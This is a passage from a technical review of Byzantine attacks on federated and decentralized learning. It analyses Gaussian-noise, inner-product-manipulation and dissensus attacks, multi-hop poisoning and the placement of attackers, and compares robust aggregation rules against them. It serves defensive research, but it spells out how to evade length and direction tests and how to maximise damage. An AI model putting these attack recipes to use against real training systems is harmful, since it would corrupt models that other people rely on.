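Experiments that add noise to updates use smaller values. Cajaraville-Aboy, Fernández-Vilas and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning*, added noise with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, tried standard deviations from 0.0005 to 0.008. In *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026), each attacker adds noise with a fixed probability in each round. According to that paper, the attack is popular partly because Gaussian noise allows exact formulas for the result.

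### Length and angle in a million dimensions

The squared length of $z$ is a sum of $d$ squares, each equal to $\sigma^2$ on average, so the length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. For a model with $d$ = 1,000,000 parameters and $\sigma$ = 0.1, this is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. The standard deviation of the length is about $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$ = 0.07 for any large $d$, so almost every draw has a length between 99.8 and 100.2.

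With a gradient of length 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary training step has length 0.1, a thousandth of the noise's length. It changes a typical parameter by about 0.0001, while the noise changes it by about 0.1. Even a hundred steps in exactly the same direction would move the model by only 10, a tenth of the noise's length.

The noise is also almost perpendicular to the gradient. The inner product of $z$ with a fixed gradient $g$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma\|g\|$. Dividing it by the lengths of $z$ and $g$ gives the cosine of the angle between them, which has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.001 here. The angle is typically within 0.06 degrees of a right angle, because the noise spreads evenly over a million perpendicular directions and only one of them is the direction of the gradient.

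The next table applies the length formula to the scales above, as if every model had a million parameters.

| Study | What the attacker sends | $\sigma$ | Length of the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 2018 | Noise instead of a gradient | 200 | 200,000 |
| Ye and colleagues | Noise instead of a model | 30 | 30,000 |
| Sinha and colleagues | Noise instead of a model | 1 | 1,000 |
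| Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues | Model plus noise with mean 0.1 | 0.1 | 141 |
| Abed and colleagues | Update plus noise | 0.0005 to 0.008 | 0.5 to 8 |

The largest noise scale is 400,000 times the smallest, so a result "under Gaussian noise" means little without the value of $\sigma$. Noise scales for gradients and models aren't directly comparable either, because the learning rate scales down noise added to a gradient but not noise added to a model.

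### The effect on a plain average

Suppose $q$ of $m$ workers replace their gradients with independent noise vectors $z_1, \dots, z_q$. Let $\bar v$ be the honest average and $\delta = q/m$ the attackers' share of the weight. The plain mean is

$$A = (1-\delta)\,\bar v + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{q} z_j .$$

The first term is the honest average, shortened by the attackers' share. The second term is zero on average. Its expected squared length is $q\sigma^2 d/m^2$, because the variances of independent noise draws add. If the attackers all sent the same noise vector, the expected squared length would be $q$ times larger. If they add noise to their honest updates instead of replacing them, the honest part keeps its full size and the noise term is the only change.

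The first-order formula for the loss doesn't register this noise, because the noise is perpendicular to the gradient on average. Its cost appears in the next term of the expansion, which depends on the curvature $h$, the rate at which the gradient changes as the model moves. Leaving out the honest workers' own noise, the expected change in the loss is

$$-\eta(1-\delta)\|g\|^2 \;+\; \frac{h\eta^2}{2}\left((1-\delta)^2\|g\|^2 + \frac{q\sigma^2 d}{m^2}\right).$$

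With 25 workers, 5 of them attackers, suppose $\sigma$ = 0.1, the model has a million parameters, and the gradient length and curvature are both 1. The useful part of the average has length 0.8. The noise has squared length 80, so its length is about 9. At a learning rate of 0.1, the useful part lowers the loss by 0.08 and the noise raises it by 0.40, so the loss rises by 0.32 per step. At a learning rate of 0.01, the useful part lowers the loss by 0.008 and the noise raises it by 0.004, so the loss falls.

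The loss eventually stops falling, though, because the useful term shrinks with the gradient while the noise stays the same. On a bowl-shaped loss with these numbers, progress stops when the gradient's length is about 0.71 and the loss is 0.25 above its minimum. Halving the learning rate halves this floor but slows training. In a neural network, large noise can also push the parameters into regions with huge gradients, where training diverges. In the 2018 experiment with $\sigma$ = 200, the noise in the mean had a standard deviation of about 24 per parameter. At the learning rate of 0.1 used for handwritten digits, it moved every parameter by about 2.4 per round, far more than the size of a typical weight.

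Lowering the learning rate does not stop inner-product manipulation. If the same five attackers use an attack scale of 9, the mean becomes $-\bar v$, and the loss rises at any learning rate. The effects of the two attacks also accumulate differently, since displacement from a steady push grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while displacement from independent noise grows with the square root of that number.

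The difference is just as large when both attacks use vectors as long as the honest average. With 5 attackers among 25 participants, inner-product manipulation shifts the mean along the gradient by −0.2 times the honest average. In a model with a million parameters, the noise shifts it along the gradient by about 0.0001 times that average, in either direction.

Blanchard and colleagues' definition of resilience covers both dangers. Its first condition requires the aggregate to have a positive inner product with the gradient on average. The plain mean meets this condition under Gaussian noise because its expected value is $(1-\delta)g$. The second condition requires the second, third and fourth moments of the aggregate's size to stay within a bound set by the honest gradients. The plain mean fails this condition because an attacker can make $\sigma$ arbitrarily large.

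The noise in Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues' experiments has a direction, because its mean of 0.1 pushes every parameter upwards. In an equal average of nine models, one such attacker shifts each parameter by 0.011 per round and adds random error of the same size. If nothing counteracts them, the shift reaches 0.11 after the experiment's ten rounds, while the random error reaches 0.035. Under this attack, the accuracy of plain averaging fell from about 98% to about 11%, close to guessing among ten digits. The constant shift probably accounts for part of the damage.

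Exchanging models instead of gradients changes the role of the learning rate. Suppose the attackers' noise adds variance $s^2$ to each parameter in every round, and all the honest models move together. Training pulls each parameter back by a fraction $\eta h$ of its error, and the variance settles at about

$$\frac{s^2}{2\eta h}.$$

A smaller learning rate now increases the damage, because training corrects the noise more slowly. Replacement with random numbers also shrinks the model itself, rather than the training step, because the numbers average to zero. A node on the torus with one neighbour sending random numbers loses a fifth of its model's size in the averaging.

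### Length tests and direction tests

Large noise is easy to detect. Blanchard and colleagues model the honest error like the noise, with an expected squared length $S^2$ equal to $d$ times a variance per parameter. The squared distance between two honest gradients is then about $2S^2$, while the squared distance between a noise vector and an honest gradient is about $S^2 + \|g\|^2 + \sigma^2 d$. If $S$ and $\|g\|$ are both 1 and the noise has length 100, these squared distances are about 2 and 10,002, so any rule that compares distances will reject the noise.

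Adding parameters lengthens the honest error and the noise by the same factor, so it doesn't help the attacker hide. It also makes both lengths more predictable. If all honest errors had the same standard deviation, a test could therefore spot an attacker whose $\sigma$ was only slightly larger. In practice, honest updates differ in length because the nodes' data differ, so a usable test has to be more lenient.

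Abed and colleagues built a defence with separate tests for length and direction. Small groups of peers check each update. For each of the network's four weight matrices, the length test compares the update with the median of the other updates the checker holds. It rejects the update if at least two matrices are more than 2.5 times as long as the median or less than a tenth as long. The direction test rejects an update if its cosine with the median update is below −0.1. With 4 attackers among 20 nodes, the two tests caught different attacks.

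| Attacker sends | Length compared with the honest update $v$ | Cosine with the median update | Length alarms per round | Direction alarms per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v + z$ | Longer by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2 d/\lVert v\rVert^2}$ | Smaller by the same factor | 5.28 | 0 |
| $-v$ | Unchanged | Opposite sign | 0.36 | 6.20 |

Reversing the sign of an update $v$ doesn't change its length, so a length test misses it. Noise moves the cosine towards zero without making it clearly negative, so it passes a direction test whose threshold is below zero. The network had about 1.66 million parameters, so the cosine of pure noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0008, and a threshold of −0.1 is more than a hundred standard deviations below zero.

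A stricter threshold would reject honest nodes. In one set of runs with uneven data, the average honest update had a cosine of only 0.226, so many must have been close to zero. Stronger noise also gains little from more attackers. Raising their number from 4 to 11 of 20 nodes lowered this defence's accuracy by about four points under noise, whereas 10 attackers who reversed signs brought it down to 13%.

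Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues found that a rule that groups models by cosine failed against noise in a decentralized network but withstood it when there was a server. They suggest the rule failed because noise changes a model's length more than its direction. That seems doubtful for noise much longer than the model, which would turn the model almost to a right angle, and it wouldn't explain why the rule worked with a server. The rule more likely failed because the nodes in their network started from different random models, so the honest models were nearly perpendicular to one another too, and the attacker's didn't stand out. With a server, all nodes start each round from the same model.

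### Noise within the honest spread

An attacker can avoid these tests by sending less noise, but this also does less harm. If the noise vector's length equals the spread of the honest updates, training with a plain average is little worse than if the attackers had dropped out and the learning rate had fallen by their share.

Rules that pick a single vector are more vulnerable. Suppose the honest error has length $S = 2$, the true gradient has length 1, and the attackers replace their gradients with noise of length 1 ($\sigma = 0.001$ for a million parameters). The squared distance is then about 8 between two honest gradients, about 6 between an attacker's vector and an honest gradient, and about 2 between two attackers' vectors. Krum therefore picks an attacker's vector, and the model takes a short step in a random direction. The same happens whenever $\sigma^2 d < S^2 - \|g\|^2$. This condition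 is easier to meet late in training, when the gradient is short. Training would stall but not reverse, much as it does when attackers send zeros.

In tests by Abed and colleagues, detection depended sharply on the scale of the noise. For a weight matrix to exceed the limit of 2.5, its noise must be about 2.3 times as long as a normal update. The defence excluded between 2% and 13% of the poisoned updates at $\sigma$ = 0.002 or below, 93% at 0.004, and all of them at 0.008.

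Accuracy nevertheless rose with the strength of the attack, from 74.65% at the weakest noise to 77.15% at the strongest, compared with 77.59% without attackers. Abed and colleagues explain that averaging absorbs noise too weak to detect. This fits the undefended runs, which did no worse when the noise doubled from 0.002 to 0.004. It doesn't explain the three-point drop at the weakest setting, where the noise in an equal average of 20 updates would be only 0.00005 per parameter. Variation between runs may be the cause. To do more damage within the honest spread, an attacker has to shift every parameter in a consistent direction, as in A Little Is Enough.

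### Noise added for privacy and noise from the link

Random noise also reaches models for reasons that have nothing to do with an attack.

| Kind of noise | Source | Messages affected | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-noise attack | Byzantine nodes | Only theirs | Whatever the attacker chooses |
| Privacy noise | Honest nodes, on purpose | All honest messages | Set by the protocol |
| Channel noise | The communication link | All messages on that link | Set by the equipment and the signal |

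Privacy noise makes it hard to work out a node's data from the models it sends. The usual standard is differential privacy, which requires that changing one training example hardly changes the probability of any message. In the algorithm of Ye and colleagues, every honest node adds Gaussian noise to its model before sending it. The standard deviation is a constant $C$ times the learning rate, so the noise shrinks as the learning rate falls. With the values in their experiments, the standard deviation would be 1.8 in the first round and 0.18 in the hundredth, while the attackers' noise would stay at 30.

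Without attackers, this fading noise leaves no lasting error in their theory. With attackers, the error that remains is of the order

$$(\rho^2 + \chi^2)(M^2 + C^2),$$

where $M$ is an upper bound on the length of the gradients, and $\rho$ and $\chi^2$ measure how far the robust rule departs from proper averaging among the honest nodes. The loss of privacy over $K$ rounds is of the order $M^2K/C^2$. Doubling $C$ therefore cuts the privacy loss to about a quarter but quadruples the noise's contribution to the error. The robust rule that keeps the attackers out also turns harmless noise into lasting error.

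Privacy noise in honest gradients can also help hide an attacker who adds no noise. In the worst case analysed in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026), honest gradients carry privacy noise while Byzantine participants send constant values that steer training in one direction.

Passing off an attack as privacy noise is harder if the protocol checks the noise. In *Giskard* (2026), a system for private aggregation among many participants, each party supplies a random whole number from a bell-shaped distribution with fixed limits. A cryptographic check replaces the number with zero if it falls outside those limits.

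Sinha and colleagues simulated a ring of 100 nodes, 33 of them Byzantine, in which every link added normally distributed channel noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to represent imperfect wireless transmission. The attackers sent noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the comparison method, Basil, each node keeps several recent models from the nodes before it in the ring and continues training from the one with the lowest loss. Basil rejected every attacker's model, but its accuracy on handwritten digits still fell to 29.4%. Its accuracy fell similarly with no attackers, so the weak channel noise on the honest links caused the drop.

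This is because, when a node averages $q$ received models, each with link noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the accumulated variance settles at about $\sigma^2/(2q\eta h)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the curvature. The learning rate fell from 0.03 to about 0.002 over 500 rounds. With $q = 1$ and $h = 1$, the standard deviation of the accumulated noise would grow from 0.04 to 0.16 per parameter, sixteen times that of a single link. Averaging the 33 models with the lowest loss out of 66 stored models, together with changes to local training, kept accuracy at 94.8%.

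Channel noise also helps a careful attacker. The average of the honest models contains less accumulated noise than any one of them, so it usually has a lower loss. A Byzantine node can therefore send this average with a large change to a single parameter, and a rule that selects models by loss can rank it above every honest neighbour's model.

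## How the attacks are sent and spread through a network

Without a server, an attacker directly reaches only its neighbours, but those neighbours pass on part of the damage in the models they send in the next round.

### From one average to many

Inner-product manipulation (IPM) has to be adapted to a network for three reasons, according to He and colleagues. The attackers may not all have links to the same honest node. Nodes exchange models, so an attacker cannot simply send a reversed gradient. No node computes a network-wide average, so the attacker has to reverse the weighted average around one particular receiver.

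The first change makes the attackers' positions matter. If two attackers on the 16-node torus stand two steps apart, two honest nodes have both as neighbours and face a Byzantine weight of 2/5. Four others face 1/5, and the remaining eight have no Byzantine neighbour. An attacker that could join under several names would raise its weight without accomplices. Sinha and colleagues rule this out by assuming senders are authenticated, so a node receives at most one model per identity.

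The model a node sends is the one it held at the start of the round plus the update from its own training. An attacker can reverse only the update or the whole model, and papers call both attacks IPM.

### Reversing the latest update

Let $\Delta_j$ be the update that honest node $j$ makes in its local step. For a receiver $i$, let $\bar x_i$ be the weighted average of the starting models of $i$ and its honest neighbours, and let $\bar\Delta_i$ be the weighted average of their updates. The attackers around node $i$ all send

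$$u_i = \bar x_i - \varepsilon\,\bar\Delta_i .$$

The honest models have total weight $1-\delta_i$ in node $i$'s average and the attackers have weight $\delta_i$. Plain averaging therefore gives

$$(1-\delta_i)(\bar x_i + \bar\Delta_i) + \delta_i\,(\bar x_i - \varepsilon\bar\Delta_i) \;=\; \bar x_i + \bigl[1-\delta_i(1+\varepsilon)\bigr]\,\bar\Delta_i .$$

The starting models come through intact, and the attack changes only the step. The step changes sign once

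$$\varepsilon > \frac{1-\delta_i}{\delta_i}.$$

This is the threshold for a server, $(m-q)/q$, with the attackers' share of the workers replaced by the weight one node gives them. If a node gives equal weight to its own model and those of its $k$ neighbours, a single attacker among the neighbours needs a scale above $k$.

| Neighbours $k$ | Threshold with one Byzantine neighbour | Threshold with two |
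|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 7 |

An attacker whose scale passes the threshold reverses its neighbours' steps, but may not reverse the average step across the network. Suppose one attacker on the 16-node torus uses a scale of 5, and all honest nodes start from the same model and make the same update. The attacker's four neighbours take a step of −0.2 times that update, while the other eleven honest nodes take a full step forward. The average over the 15 honest nodes is 0.68 of a normal step. To reverse this average, the attacker needs a scale above 17.75, compared with 15 if it were one of 16 clients connected to a server.

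Inner-product manipulation is simplest when nodes exchange updates instead of models. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023) uses an algorithm in which each node averages the updates it receives and applies the result to its own personalised model. An attacker could then send $-\varepsilon$ times the average update without knowing any node's starting model.

### Reversing the whole model

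Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues apply the IPM formula to the models themselves. Every attacker sends $-\varepsilon$ times the average honest model. If all honest models equal $x$, plain averaging gives

$$(1-\delta)\,x - \delta\varepsilon\,x = \bigl[1-\delta(1+\varepsilon)\bigr]\,x .$$

The factor is the same as before, but it now multiplies the whole model. With $\delta = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is 0.78. At this value, an attack on the update would slow training by 22%, which honest nodes might hardly notice, while an attack on the whole model removes 22% of every parameter in every round. Ignoring local training, about 8% of the original model ($0.78^{10}$) is left after ten rounds.

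Training partly counteracts the shrinking. Take the one-parameter loss $\tfrac12(x-a)^2$ with a learning rate of 0.1, and suppose every honest node faces this attack. Each round moves the model a tenth of the way to $a$ and then multiplies it by 0.78, so it settles at about 0.26$a$. A neural network probably recovers less well. With five layers of weights and no bias terms, shrinking every weight to about 0.08 of its size shrinks the outputs to about four millionths of their size. The scores of all classes shrink together, so their ranking may survive, but the gradients also become tiny, so training can do little to restore the weights.

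Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues placed 2 attackers among 20 nodes with eight neighbours each, and used scales of 0.5 and 100. They give $N/M - 1$ as the scale at which the mean changes sign, where $M$ of the $N$ models are malicious, which is 9 for the whole network. However, an honest node averages only nine models, so its threshold is 8 with one malicious neighbour and 3.5 with two. The difference doesn't matter for their two scales, because 0.5 is well below all these thresholds and 100 is well above them. With one or two malicious neighbours, an equal average of nine models keeps 83% or 67% of the model per round at a scale of 0.5. At 100, it multiplies the model by about −10 or −21, which ruins it in a single round.

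In their 2025 paper on gossip, Gaucher and colleagues use a third form. For each receiver, the attacker starts from the receiver's own model and subtracts a multiple of the average honest model:

$$u_i = x_i - \zeta_i\,\bar x .$$

The attack starts from the receiver's model because in a sparse network the average of all honest models can be far from anything the receiver normally sees. A line search sets $\zeta_i$ for each receiver to move the output of its aggregation rule as far as possible. If $x_i$ is close to $\bar x$, the message is about $(1-\zeta_i)\bar x$, which is whole-model IPM at scale $\zeta_i - 1$. A small $\zeta_i$ keeps the message near the receiver's model and still shrinks that model a little in every round.

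| Study | What nodes exchange | What the attackers send | Part reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 2019 | Gradients, through a server | $-\varepsilon$ times the average gradient | The update |
| Gaucher and colleagues, 2026 | Gradients, through a server | $1-\tau$ times the average gradient, with $\tau$ found by search | The update |
| He and colleagues | Models, between neighbours | IPM with the three changes, but no explicit formula | Not specified |
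| Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues | Models, between neighbours | $-\varepsilon$ times the average model | The whole model |
| Gaucher and colleagues, 2025 | Models, between neighbours | Receiver's model minus $\zeta_i$ times the average model | The whole model |

The same scale therefore describes very different attacks in different papers, some more visible than others. For example, if honest models have length 50 and their updates have length 0.5, a message at scale 0.1 lies about 0.55 from the honest models when it reverses the update, but about 55 when it reverses the whole model.

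Gaussian noise needs no such adaptation, since it can replace a model as easily as a gradient.

### Reaching nodes several hops away

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that a single attacker can shift the model of a node it has no link to. Suppose the attacker $b$ wants to add a vector $v$ to the model of a node $h$ hops away. Number the nodes on the path from 1 to $h$, with the target last, and let $k_s$ be the number of neighbours of node $s$. Under plain averaging with equal weights, the attacker sends, once,

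$$x_b + v\,\prod_{s=1}^{h}(k_s+1),$$

and the shift arrives $h$ rounds later. The product compensates for dilution, since each node on the way divides what it receives by the number of models it averages.

Suppose the target is two hops from the attacker, and the target and the node between them each have four neighbours. Each of the two nodes averages five models, its own and its neighbours', so the attacker's change is divided by 5 × 5 = 25 by the time it reaches the target. To raise one of the target's parameters by 0.1, the attacker adds 2.5 to that parameter in its message. The parameter rises by 0.5 at the node in between, which is five times the shift intended for the target. That node sends its model on in the next round, and the target's parameter rises by 0.1 after averaging.

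The proof assumes only one path. Real networks often have several, so the attacker can add a smaller shift. On the 16-node torus, an attacker at node 6 reaches node 8 through both node 5 and node 7, so adding 12.5 times the desired shift is enough. Node 16 is four hops away, so the formula gives 5⁴ = 625 times the desired shift. But 24 shortest paths lead there, so the attacker needs only 625/24, or about 26 times.

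The order of steps also slightly affects how the shift spreads. In Guo and colleagues' algorithm, a node computes its gradient at the model it held before averaging, so intermediate nodes pass the shift on exactly. In the standard algorithm, they first train on the altered model, which changes the shift slightly before they send it.

Such a message is large compared with the shift it produces, and a node next to the attacker could spot it. The theorem is more useful as proof that indirect links give no protection under plain averaging than as a practical attack method. An attacker with time can instead send a smaller message in every round.

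### A small push in every round

Gabrielli and Tolomei model this case. In every round, each attacker sends the model it would otherwise have sent, plus a fixed vector $p$. They ignore the reaction of local training, so that only the averaging matters. With a single attacker $b$, the displacement of node $i$ after $T$ rounds is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (W^t)_{ib}\; p .$$

Here $W$ is the matrix of mixing weights, and $(W^t)_{ib}$ is the share of a message from $b$ that ends up in node $i$'s model after $t$ rounds, counting all routes. If $b$ sends fresh Gaussian noise every round, each parameter of node $i$ instead has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\sum_t (W^t)_{ib}^2}$.

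The next table applies both formulas to one attacker on the 16-node torus over ten rounds.

| Hops from the attacker | Honest nodes | First affected in round | Displacement under a fixed push | Standard deviation under fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.86 $p$ | 0.30 $\sigma$ |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.57 $p$ | 0.19 $\sigma$ |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.44 $p$ | 0.16 $\sigma$ |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.36 $p$ | 0.14 $\sigma$ |

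After ten rounds, the attacker's neighbours have moved more than twice as far as the most distant node. After 100 rounds the difference has nearly vanished. The fixed push has moved every node by 6.0 to 6.5 times $p$, while noise has moved them by only 0.61 to 0.66 times $\sigma$. IPM acts like the fixed push, so it does more harm than noise of the same size to both neighbouring and distant nodes.

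An attacker can also reuse a random vector to push models in a fixed direction. Gabrielli and Tolomei tested this on handwritten digits with 50 nodes, 5 of them attackers, over 30 rounds of plain averaging. The attackers drew one random direction and kept adding it to their models, at 64 times the length of their own model in the first round. The experiment compared ways of choosing which five nodes to corrupt.

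One method places attackers at the set of nodes whose messages, summed over all rounds, give honest nodes the greatest average exposure. The weights on each message add up to 1 across the network, so an attacker wastes only the part that flows back to itself or to another attacker. Little flows back to attackers in good positions, such as well-separated nodes with many links to honest nodes.

| Network | Random positions | Best-connected nodes | Gabrielli and Tolomei's method |
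|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tight groups in a ring | 18.2 | 18.4 | 21.2 |
| A few hubs with many links | 14.1 | 19.6 | 20.5 |
| Dense core with a sparse edge | 13.1 | 19.3 | 20.8 |
| Links only between nodes close in space | 15.2 | 15.3 | 20.6 |

Damage is measured as the percentage points of accuracy that honest nodes lost, averaged over five runs. Corrupting the best-connected nodes worked well in networks with hubs, but in networks without hubs it did no more damage than corrupting nodes at random. Tests that place attackers at random may therefore understate the danger, by more than a third in the network with a dense core.

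The simple model has limits because training can erase a small change before it travels far. On a ring, a backdoor survived only for some hops from its source. In the accuracy experiment, accuracy fell by only about 20 points even though the pushes were enormous. Honest nodes trained for a full pass over their data between exchanges, which probably undid much of the damage.

### Different messages for different neighbours

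In the attacks described so far, the attacker could send every neighbour the same message, but it can also tailor a message to each one. The overriding attack of Raynal and colleagues, which cancels the honest models around each neighbour, drove every honest user to a model whose parameters were all zero. That model classified 9.8% of handwritten digits correctly.

Tailoring can also serve to keep honest nodes apart. He and colleagues designed the dissensus attack for this purpose. Around node $i$, every attacker sends

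$$u_i = x_i - \frac{s}{\delta_i}\sum_{k\ \text{honest}} W_{ik}\,(x_k - x_i),$$

where $s$ is the strength of the attack and the sum runs over node $i$'s honest neighbours. The sum is the move that averaging would have made towards them. The attacker sends a model on the opposite side of $x_i$, and dividing by $\delta_i$ makes up for its limited weight. After plain averaging, node $i$ holds

$$x_i + (1-s)\sum_{k\ \text{honest}} W_{ik}\,(x_k - x_i).$$

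At $s = 1$, node $i$ keeps its own model, as if it had not communicated. A smaller $s$ slows agreement, and a larger $s$ pushes the node away from its honest neighbours. He et al. used $s = 1.5$ in their training experiments.

In the three-node line from the start, such a message can be identical to an honest one. After the local step, A holds 0 and B holds 3, and each link has weight 1/3. If C is an attacker using $s = 1$, it sends B the value 3 − 3 · (1/3)(0 − 3) = 6, and B's average stays at 3. An honest C also sent 6 in the original example, because its data pulled its model that way, so B can't tell the two cases apart from this one message. With $s = 1.5$, C sends 7.5 and B moves to 3.5, away from A.

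Unlike IPM, which moves the average honest model in a bad direction, the dissensus attack leaves this average unchanged. The weights between honest nodes are symmetric, so the push on $i$ away from $k$ cancels the push on $k$ away from $i$. The attack does harm by forcing nodes to learn from their own data alone, so the harm should be small when all nodes hold similar data and large when each holds only some of the classes.

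He and colleagues also state that averaging recovers the correct consensus on a complete graph despite the attack, but they prove only that the pushes cancel in the network-wide average. If the attacker tailors its message to each node, then at $s = 1$ every node still keeps its own model on any graph, including a complete one. The attack is harmless when all the pushes go into a single average, as with a server, because they cancel.

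The zero-sum attack of Peng and Ling, which He and colleagues discuss, has a similar purpose to the dissensus attack but is cruder. The attackers send models that cancel the honest ones, so the average is zero. With equal weights, this is whole-model IPM at the threshold $(1-\delta)/\delta$. Its messages lie far from the receiver's model, whereas a dissensus message can lie close to it. Gaucher and colleagues showed in 2025 that, for small averaging steps, the dissensus direction most increases disagreement between honest neighbours in the next round. They considered this short-sighted and designed an attack, called spectral heterogeneity, that takes many future rounds into account.

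On the 16-node torus, a Gaussian-noise attacker that sends the same random vector to all four neighbours moves the honest average by about 0.053$\sigma$ per parameter. Sending each neighbour a separate random vector moves the average only half as much but increases the spread between honest models by about a quarter.

### Compared with a server

Raynal and colleagues tested what tailored messages add by running the same attack with and without a server. They used eight honest users and one attacker, and let every user exchange models with all the others, so that the attacker had the same weight of 1/9 in both systems. In the "noisy attack", the attacker returns each user's own model with a little random noise mixed in:

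$$u_i = (1-\beta)\,x_i + \beta z, \qquad \beta = 0.05,$$

where each entry of $z$ is a random number between 0 and 0.01. The noise is uniform, not Gaussian. With a server the attacker can send only one vector, so it uses the average honest model in place of $x_i$. Accuracy fell further in the network than with the server.

The noise probably had little to do with it, since $\beta z$ changes a parameter by at most 0.00006 in an average of nine models. Given the same noise, the average of the eight honest users' new models is also the same in both systems. But each user in the network keeps 0.95/9, or about 11%, of its distance from the average, whereas one round of honest averaging would have removed all of it. The users held data from different classes, so each model leaned towards its own classes. The experiment isolates the effect of tailored messages, but the "noisy attack" is closer to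 a mild dissensus attack than to a noise attack.

Raynal and colleagues argue that decentralized learning can never be more robust than federated learning. One of their reasons is that with a server, each of $n$ users has a $1/n$ share in the result, while a user in a sparse network has a much larger share in its neighbours' models. On the 16-node torus, a user's share is 1/5 instead of 1/16.

An attacker has more influence over the most exposed nodes in a decentralized network than over the clients of a server, which is why such a system has been called only as robust as its least protected user. It does not necessarily have more influence over the average node. On a torus, the attacker's weights across its four neighbours add up to 4/5, and it has no weight elsewhere. With a server, its weights across all honest clients add up to 15/16. Gabrielli and Tolomei point out that a poisoned update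 that gets past a server reaches every client in one round, while in a network it spreads hop by hop.

An attacker can also lie about its number of neighbours to increase the weight they give it. An attacker with ten neighbours, each of which has two neighbours, gets a Metropolis–Hastings weight of 1/11 from each if it tells the truth, or 0.91 in total. If it claims to have only two neighbours, it gets 1/3 from each, or 3.33 in total. He and colleagues note that lying cannot raise the attacker's weight at node $i$ above $1/(k_i+1)$, where $k_i$ is node $i$'s number of neighbours. This limits the harm to any one node but not to the network.

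Secure broadcast protocols can remove the advantage of tailored messages. He and colleagues note that where all nodes can communicate directly, these protocols can guarantee that every honest node receives an identical copy of each message. This requires extra communication and is much harder in a sparse network. On the 16-node torus, no two neighbours of an attacker are directly linked, so they could compare what it sent them only through other nodes.

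## How aggregation rules withstand the two attacks

A node in a sparse network has only a few received models to compare when it decides which to trust. Some robust rules drop outlying values or models, some limit how much any neighbour can influence the node's model, some evaluate the received models on the node's own data, and some combine several tests.

We can compare the aggregation rules on a small example. A node on the torus has a single parameter, with value 1. Its three honest neighbours hold 0, 2 and 5, so the average of the four honest values is 2. Its fourth neighbour is Byzantine and can send one of three values: −1 (IPM on the whole model at a scale of 0.5), −200 (the same attack at a scale of 100) or 40 (one draw of Gaussian noise). All five models have weight 1/5.

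| Rule | What the node does | New value if the attacker sends −1 | −200 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | Averages all five models | 1.4 | −38.4 | 9.6 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the largest and smallest value, averages the rest | 1 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Krum | Picks the model with the closest neighbours | 0 or 1 (tie) | 1 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour averaging | Drops the model farthest from its own, averages the rest | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
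| ClippedGossip, radius 2 | Lets no model pull from more than 2 away | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| ClippedGossip, radius 5 | Lets no model pull from more than 5 away | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| UBAR | Averages neighbours that pass a distance test and a loss test, then mixes the result with its own model | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The table leaves out the training step, and for UBAR it assumes that the value 2 fits the node's own data best. Nearest-neighbour averaging recovers the exact honest average when the attacker's message is extreme, but under the small-scale attack it drops the honest 5 and keeps the attacker's −1.

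### Dropping extreme values and distant models

In this example, IPM does the same damage to the trimmed mean at scale 0.5 as at scale 100. At both scales, the rule removes the attacker's value and the honest 5, so the node ends at 1 instead of 2. BRIDGE, a method from 2019, runs the trimmed mean at every node of a network.

Suppose the four honest values of a parameter vary around their mean with a normal distribution of standard deviation $s$. If the attacker's value is below all of them, the rule returns the average of the three lowest honest values, which is typically about $0.34s$ below the honest mean. Under IPM this shift has the same direction every round, whereas under Gaussian noise its sign is random, so most of the shifts cancel out.

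In 2024, Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues tested these filters on a network of 20 nodes, two of them attackers, over ten rounds of training on handwritten digits, with similar data at every node. The next table gives the accuracy of the honest nodes with two malicious neighbours out of eight. Multi-Krum averages the models with the best Krum scores, here a quarter of them. Clustering splits the models into two groups by the angles between them and averages the larger group.

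| Rule | No attack | Gaussian noise | IPM, scale 0.5 | IPM, scale 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 94.6% | 10.9% | 93.4% | 10.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 95.4% | 10.9% | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| Median | 94.9% | 93.0% | 89.2% | 92.0% |
| Krum | 93.8% | 95.6% | 10.2% | 94.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 94.4% | 92.0% | 87.1% | 95.1% |
| Clustering | 94.4% | 9.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |

Differences of a point or two mean little here. If the attackers were nodes 5 and 11, as in one of the paper's figures, only three honest nodes had two malicious neighbours.

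The trimmed mean did as badly as the plain mean, probably because it dropped nothing. It was set to drop a tenth of the values at each end, which with eight models is 0.8 of a value and apparently rounded down to zero. Under IPM at scale 100, its accuracy matched the plain mean's to two decimals. With a server and 20 models, the same setting dropped two values at each end, and accuracy stayed at about 98% under both noise and large-scale IPM.

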